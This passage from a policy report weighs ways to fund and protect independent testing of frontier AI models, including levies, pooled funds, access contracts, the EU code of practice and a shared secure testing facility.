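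If ten evaluators each used $600,000 of tokens a year, the bill would be $6 million. That is more than half of CAISSI's budget, but only 1.4% of the yearly cost of the 2023 plan for NAIRR. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argues that government and philanthropy could together fund a network of independent testing institutes, partly with money that now subsidises technology companies.

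Taxpayers who paid list price would add to AI companies' profits. Discounts would help, but the developer shouldn't decide who gets them. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) studied six developers in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* and recommended subsidised API access. They also found that developers act as gatekeepers and can favour research that fits their own priorities or threatens their business less. A published discount for every qualified evaluator would lower the cost without giving developers that choice.

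Buying tokens wouldn't give evaluators privileged access, just as Consumer Reports can't buy a car that isn't yet on sale.

### A compulsory levy on developers

With a levy, developers pay for testing but can't decide how much they pay or who receives the money. A public body collects it and passes it to evaluators. In the United States, Congress could authorise both the levy and the spending in one law, which would avoid the legal doubts about agencies accepting gifts.

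The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American companies, gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies. Larger companies pay more, and none can lower its share by complaining about an inspection. But the fee funds only the inspectors, and each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. A similar fee on AI developers could fund a public body to recheck evaluators' work.

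The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. It bills them by the hour for reviewing applications and charges reactor operators an annual fee. Congress sets the commission's budget, so a company can't shrink it by withholding a donation. But hourly billing gives companies a reason to want shorter reviews, and in 2024 Congress lowered the rate for companies applying to build advanced reactors.

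Drug-review fees are more controversial. The US Food and Drug Administration has charged companies for reviewing new drugs since 1992 and commits to target times for its decisions in return. It renegotiates those commitments with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees. Supporters credit the fees with ending long delays, while critics think they encourage the agency to hurry and to treat drug companies as customers. An AI testing body would have a similar conflict of interest if it had to renegotiate its funding with OpenAI and Google every few years. Legislators could reduce the conflict by funding the body through a permanent levy and not promising faster reviews in exchange.

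New York already has a levy on AI developers, but the money doesn't fund outside evaluators. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers of the most advanced models must share the state's cost of administering the law if they and their affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer that doesn't pay its share may not develop, deploy or operate such a model in the state. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

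Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (*Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, 2026) in the US House of Representatives in July. The bill would also charge developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of a federal register of large developers.

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, has proposed a levy for another purpose. It would charge every commercial AI provider in Europe, including American and Chinese ones, a share of its revenue, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. The money would support European culture, and Mistral would gain legal certainty about training on copyrighted work. Developers might accept a levy to fund testing more readily if it also brought them something they wanted, such as one set of tests that several governments recognised.

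### How much a levy could raise

Under the FRONTIER Act, a "very large" developer must have earned more than $5 billion, and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, over the previous three years. A company just above the revenue threshold would have earned an average of about $1.67 billion a year. A hypothetical levy of 0.1% of that revenue would cost it about $1.67 million a year, and six such companies would together pay about $10 million a year.

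That sum equals CAISSI's annual budget. It would also give ten evaluators $1 million each, enough to buy the $400,000 of general computing and $600,000 of tokens that the hypothetical evaluator in the earlier example received from its donor. Companies with higher revenue would pay more, so the rate could be lower.

A fixed rate would make evaluators' income rise and fall with the industry's. If the six companies' revenue halved, the levy would raise only $5 million. New York avoids this by charging developers for the state's actual costs. With that approach, the evaluators would still receive $10 million, and the companies would pay 0.2% of their lower revenue.

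Legislators would also have to decide which revenue to count. Google and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising, so a levy on total revenue would cost them much more than it would cost a company that sells only AI. A levy on AI revenue alone would be fairer but easier to avoid, since a company could attribute its AI income to other products.

### A pooled fund that assigns evaluators

Companies could also pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the evaluators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. It estimates this at $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. A charge on capital spending would favour developers that rent chips over those that build data centres.

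An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum standards for evaluators' experience and security, and move evaluators to a different developer after a fixed period. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is a partial precedent. A separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. The Gujarat pollution trial offers better evidence for assigning evaluators, although the researchers changed several other things at the same time. Apollo Research charges developers directly and says this is its practice until the field is mature enough for other mechanisms.

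A voluntary fund would still depend on its contributors. A company that disliked a report could stop paying, and if two or three companies supplied most of the money, the fund might avoid upsetting them. A compulsory levy would solve that problem, but a developer could still refuse to admit the evaluator the fund assigned.

Rotation also has a drawback, because each new evaluator has to learn how a company works. METR's team spent eleven weeks on a single assessment at Anthropic. Few other organisations could do the same work, so a fund might have to train new evaluators before it could rotate them.

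The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire an evaluator of their choice from organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would report on the developer's safety measures at least every six months. The department would set conflict-of-interest rules and could revoke the licence of an evaluator that lost its independence. A developer could still look for the most lenient evaluator, but leniency would endanger the evaluator's business, because it could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too risky.

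### What fixed access terms would change

A developer and an evaluator could agree in advance what access the evaluator will get, how long it will last and what can end it. These terms make the evaluator less likely to lose the developer's support. Public money also helps, because an evaluator that has it would lose less if the developer withdrew its support.

In the earlier hypothetical, public funding for computing and tokens lowered the evaluator's expected loss from publishing a finding from $400,000 to $300,000. If a contract instead cut the added chance of losing support from 10% to 2%, the expected loss would be $80,000, even if all the tokens were still gifts.

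The contract would need to cover both current and future models. It should also require the developer to give notice and written reasons before ending access early. Twenty business days' notice would let the evaluator finish most tests it had begun, judging by the EU code's minimum for an evaluation. An outside arbitrator could decide whether the developer's reasons were valid.

The contract could let a developer correct errors before publication and ask for time to fix a security flaw, but not approve the conclusions. It could also require the evaluator to mark every redaction. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could read the full report if an official thought the developer had redacted too much. Such a review would have been useful for METR's November assessment of Anthropic, where readers had no independent check on the redactions.

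Governments don't always publish their terms. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, noted that the full US testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic weren't public. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the government was entitled to notice before a company withdrew. The announcement also didn't explain what would happen if a developer ignored the test results.

Even perfect terms wouldn't have kept Claude Fable 5 available to evaluators during the US block of June 2026.

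### The EU code of practice

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice commit to providing some free access that would otherwise be a favour. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

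Before releasing a model, a developer must normally have qualified outside evaluators test it. The code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the developer to give the evaluators enough computing for their tests, including long and repeated ones. The developer needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse their inputs or the model's responses.

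The developer doesn't need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe as one that has already met the code's standards. The second is when the developer searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

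After release, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers to give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market
- its written reasoning, if available
- the version with the fewest safeguards

This covers both ordinary and privileged access, with a similar exemption for models no riskier than an approved one. The developer can provide access through an API, on its own premises or hardware, or by releasing the weights. It must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators, but it still makes the selection.

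The code also bars developers from "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure may not delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would make the danger materially worse.

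These rules would probably stop a developer from suing an evaluator or suspending its account, but they may not stop the developer from choosing someone else to test its next model. The rules on access after release set no minimum period and don't require notice before access ends. An evaluator that wants to test several generations of models therefore still has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

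### Protection for other researchers

University researchers with ordinary accounts may get no help from the EU code, because its commitments apply to evaluators that developers select. Harrington and Vermeulen found that few developers offered adequate appeals to researchers whose accounts they had suspended. They recommended a fast appeals process and broader legal protection for good-faith testing, like the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

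Harrington and Vermeulen also wanted developers to label model versions clearly and keep them stable. Otherwise, a researcher who repeats a test and gets a different result can't tell whether it comes from chance or from a change to the model. A developer could meet this request by keeping each tested version available for a year, though it would have to pay to keep old models running.

Their most ambitious recommendation was that policymakers create an access programme run by an independent intermediary. The intermediary could judge a university group's proposal on its merits, so the group wouldn't need a relationship with the developer. It could also check the group's security once and share the result with several companies, which would spare small teams from repeating the check.

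### Security conditions for outside testing

Developers are more likely to accept fixed terms if they trust evaluators to keep their models safe. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines how to make that possible. The researchers did the work for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with Google's support. They consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and considered only closed models and non-government evaluators.

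For each kind of access to a model, the RUSI framework rates risks such as theft of the model, accidental leaks and stolen passwords as low, medium or high. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous, because an attacker could remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. Sending requests and reading answers is among the least dangerous. These ratings rest largely on expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Still, a developer that refused low-risk access on security grounds would have to explain why its case was different.

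The framework then matches the risks with protections. Some are technical, such as secure areas from which nobody can copy the weights. Others are contractual, such as rules for reporting leaks and legal protection for good-faith research.

One protection is a key that expires automatically. If METR's stolen key had stopped working after seven days, the thief could have used about $200,000 of credits instead of $600,000. But an expiry date gives the developer regular opportunities to end access without explanation. A contract could prevent this by requiring the developer to replace each expired key until the agreed period ends.

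As another protection, the RUSI framework recommends that developers review patterns in evaluators' requests, which could reveal an attempt to copy the model. This conflicts with the EU code's ban on analysing those requests without permission. Someone other than the developer could review them instead.

### A facility that neither side controls alone

A shared testing facility could provide independent review. The developer would bring its encrypted weights, and the evaluator would bring its tests. Both would run in a sealed environment that hid the weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. The facility's own staff would watch for theft and check what left the building.

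The RUSI framework doesn't propose this kind of joint control, but others have tried parts of it. AVERI kept its questions for Gemini hidden from Google, and OpenAI let a government laboratory run one of its models on the Venado supercomputer. A shared facility would combine these two arrangements.

If a test required two encryption keys, one held by the developer and one by the evaluator, either could stop it. If there were three keys and any two were enough, a public body could hold the third. It could then help the evaluator finish a test that the developer wanted to stop, or help the developer shut out an evaluator that tried to steal the weights.

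From 2010, the Chinese company Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff tested its telecoms equipment. A board led by a senior British cybersecurity official later oversaw the work. In 2019, the board reported serious flaws in Huawei's engineering and said it could give only limited assurance about the risks. Huawei's funding didn't prevent this criticism, probably because the government oversaw the centre and could keep Huawei's equipment out of British networks.

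A government with less power over a developer might struggle to get such terms. The developer could refuse to supply its weights, or supply only those of an older model. The facility would also attract spies and thieves, and one serious leak could end companies' cooperation. A single site shared by several evaluators would be easier to guard than a copy of the weights at each evaluator.

### Laws that compel access

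Unlike payment, a law can require a developer to submit a model it would otherwise refuse to share. For example, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar the most powerful models from the market until their developers submitted them to the Department of Energy for testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

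### How each remedy affects the three kinds of dependence

| Remedy | General computing | Ordinary use of a closed model | Privileged access to a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money to buy at ordinary prices | Replaces gifts | Replaces gifts while the developer will sell | No effect |
| Compulsory levy | Replaces gifts while the law lasts | Replaces gifts while the developer will sell | Pays for the work but doesn't secure permission |
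| Pooled fund that assigns evaluators | Replaces gifts while companies contribute | Replaces gifts while the developer will sell | Takes the choice of evaluator from the developer, which can still refuse entry |
| Fixed access terms | Stop a donor from withdrawing early | Protect the account for the agreed period | Protect access for the agreed period, unless a government blocks it |
| Shared secure facility | Supplies machines for tests held there | Little effect | Stops the developer from watching a test or ending it alone, once it supplies the weights |
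| Law compelling access | No effect | Can require the developer to serve evaluators | Can require the developer to grant access, where the law applies |
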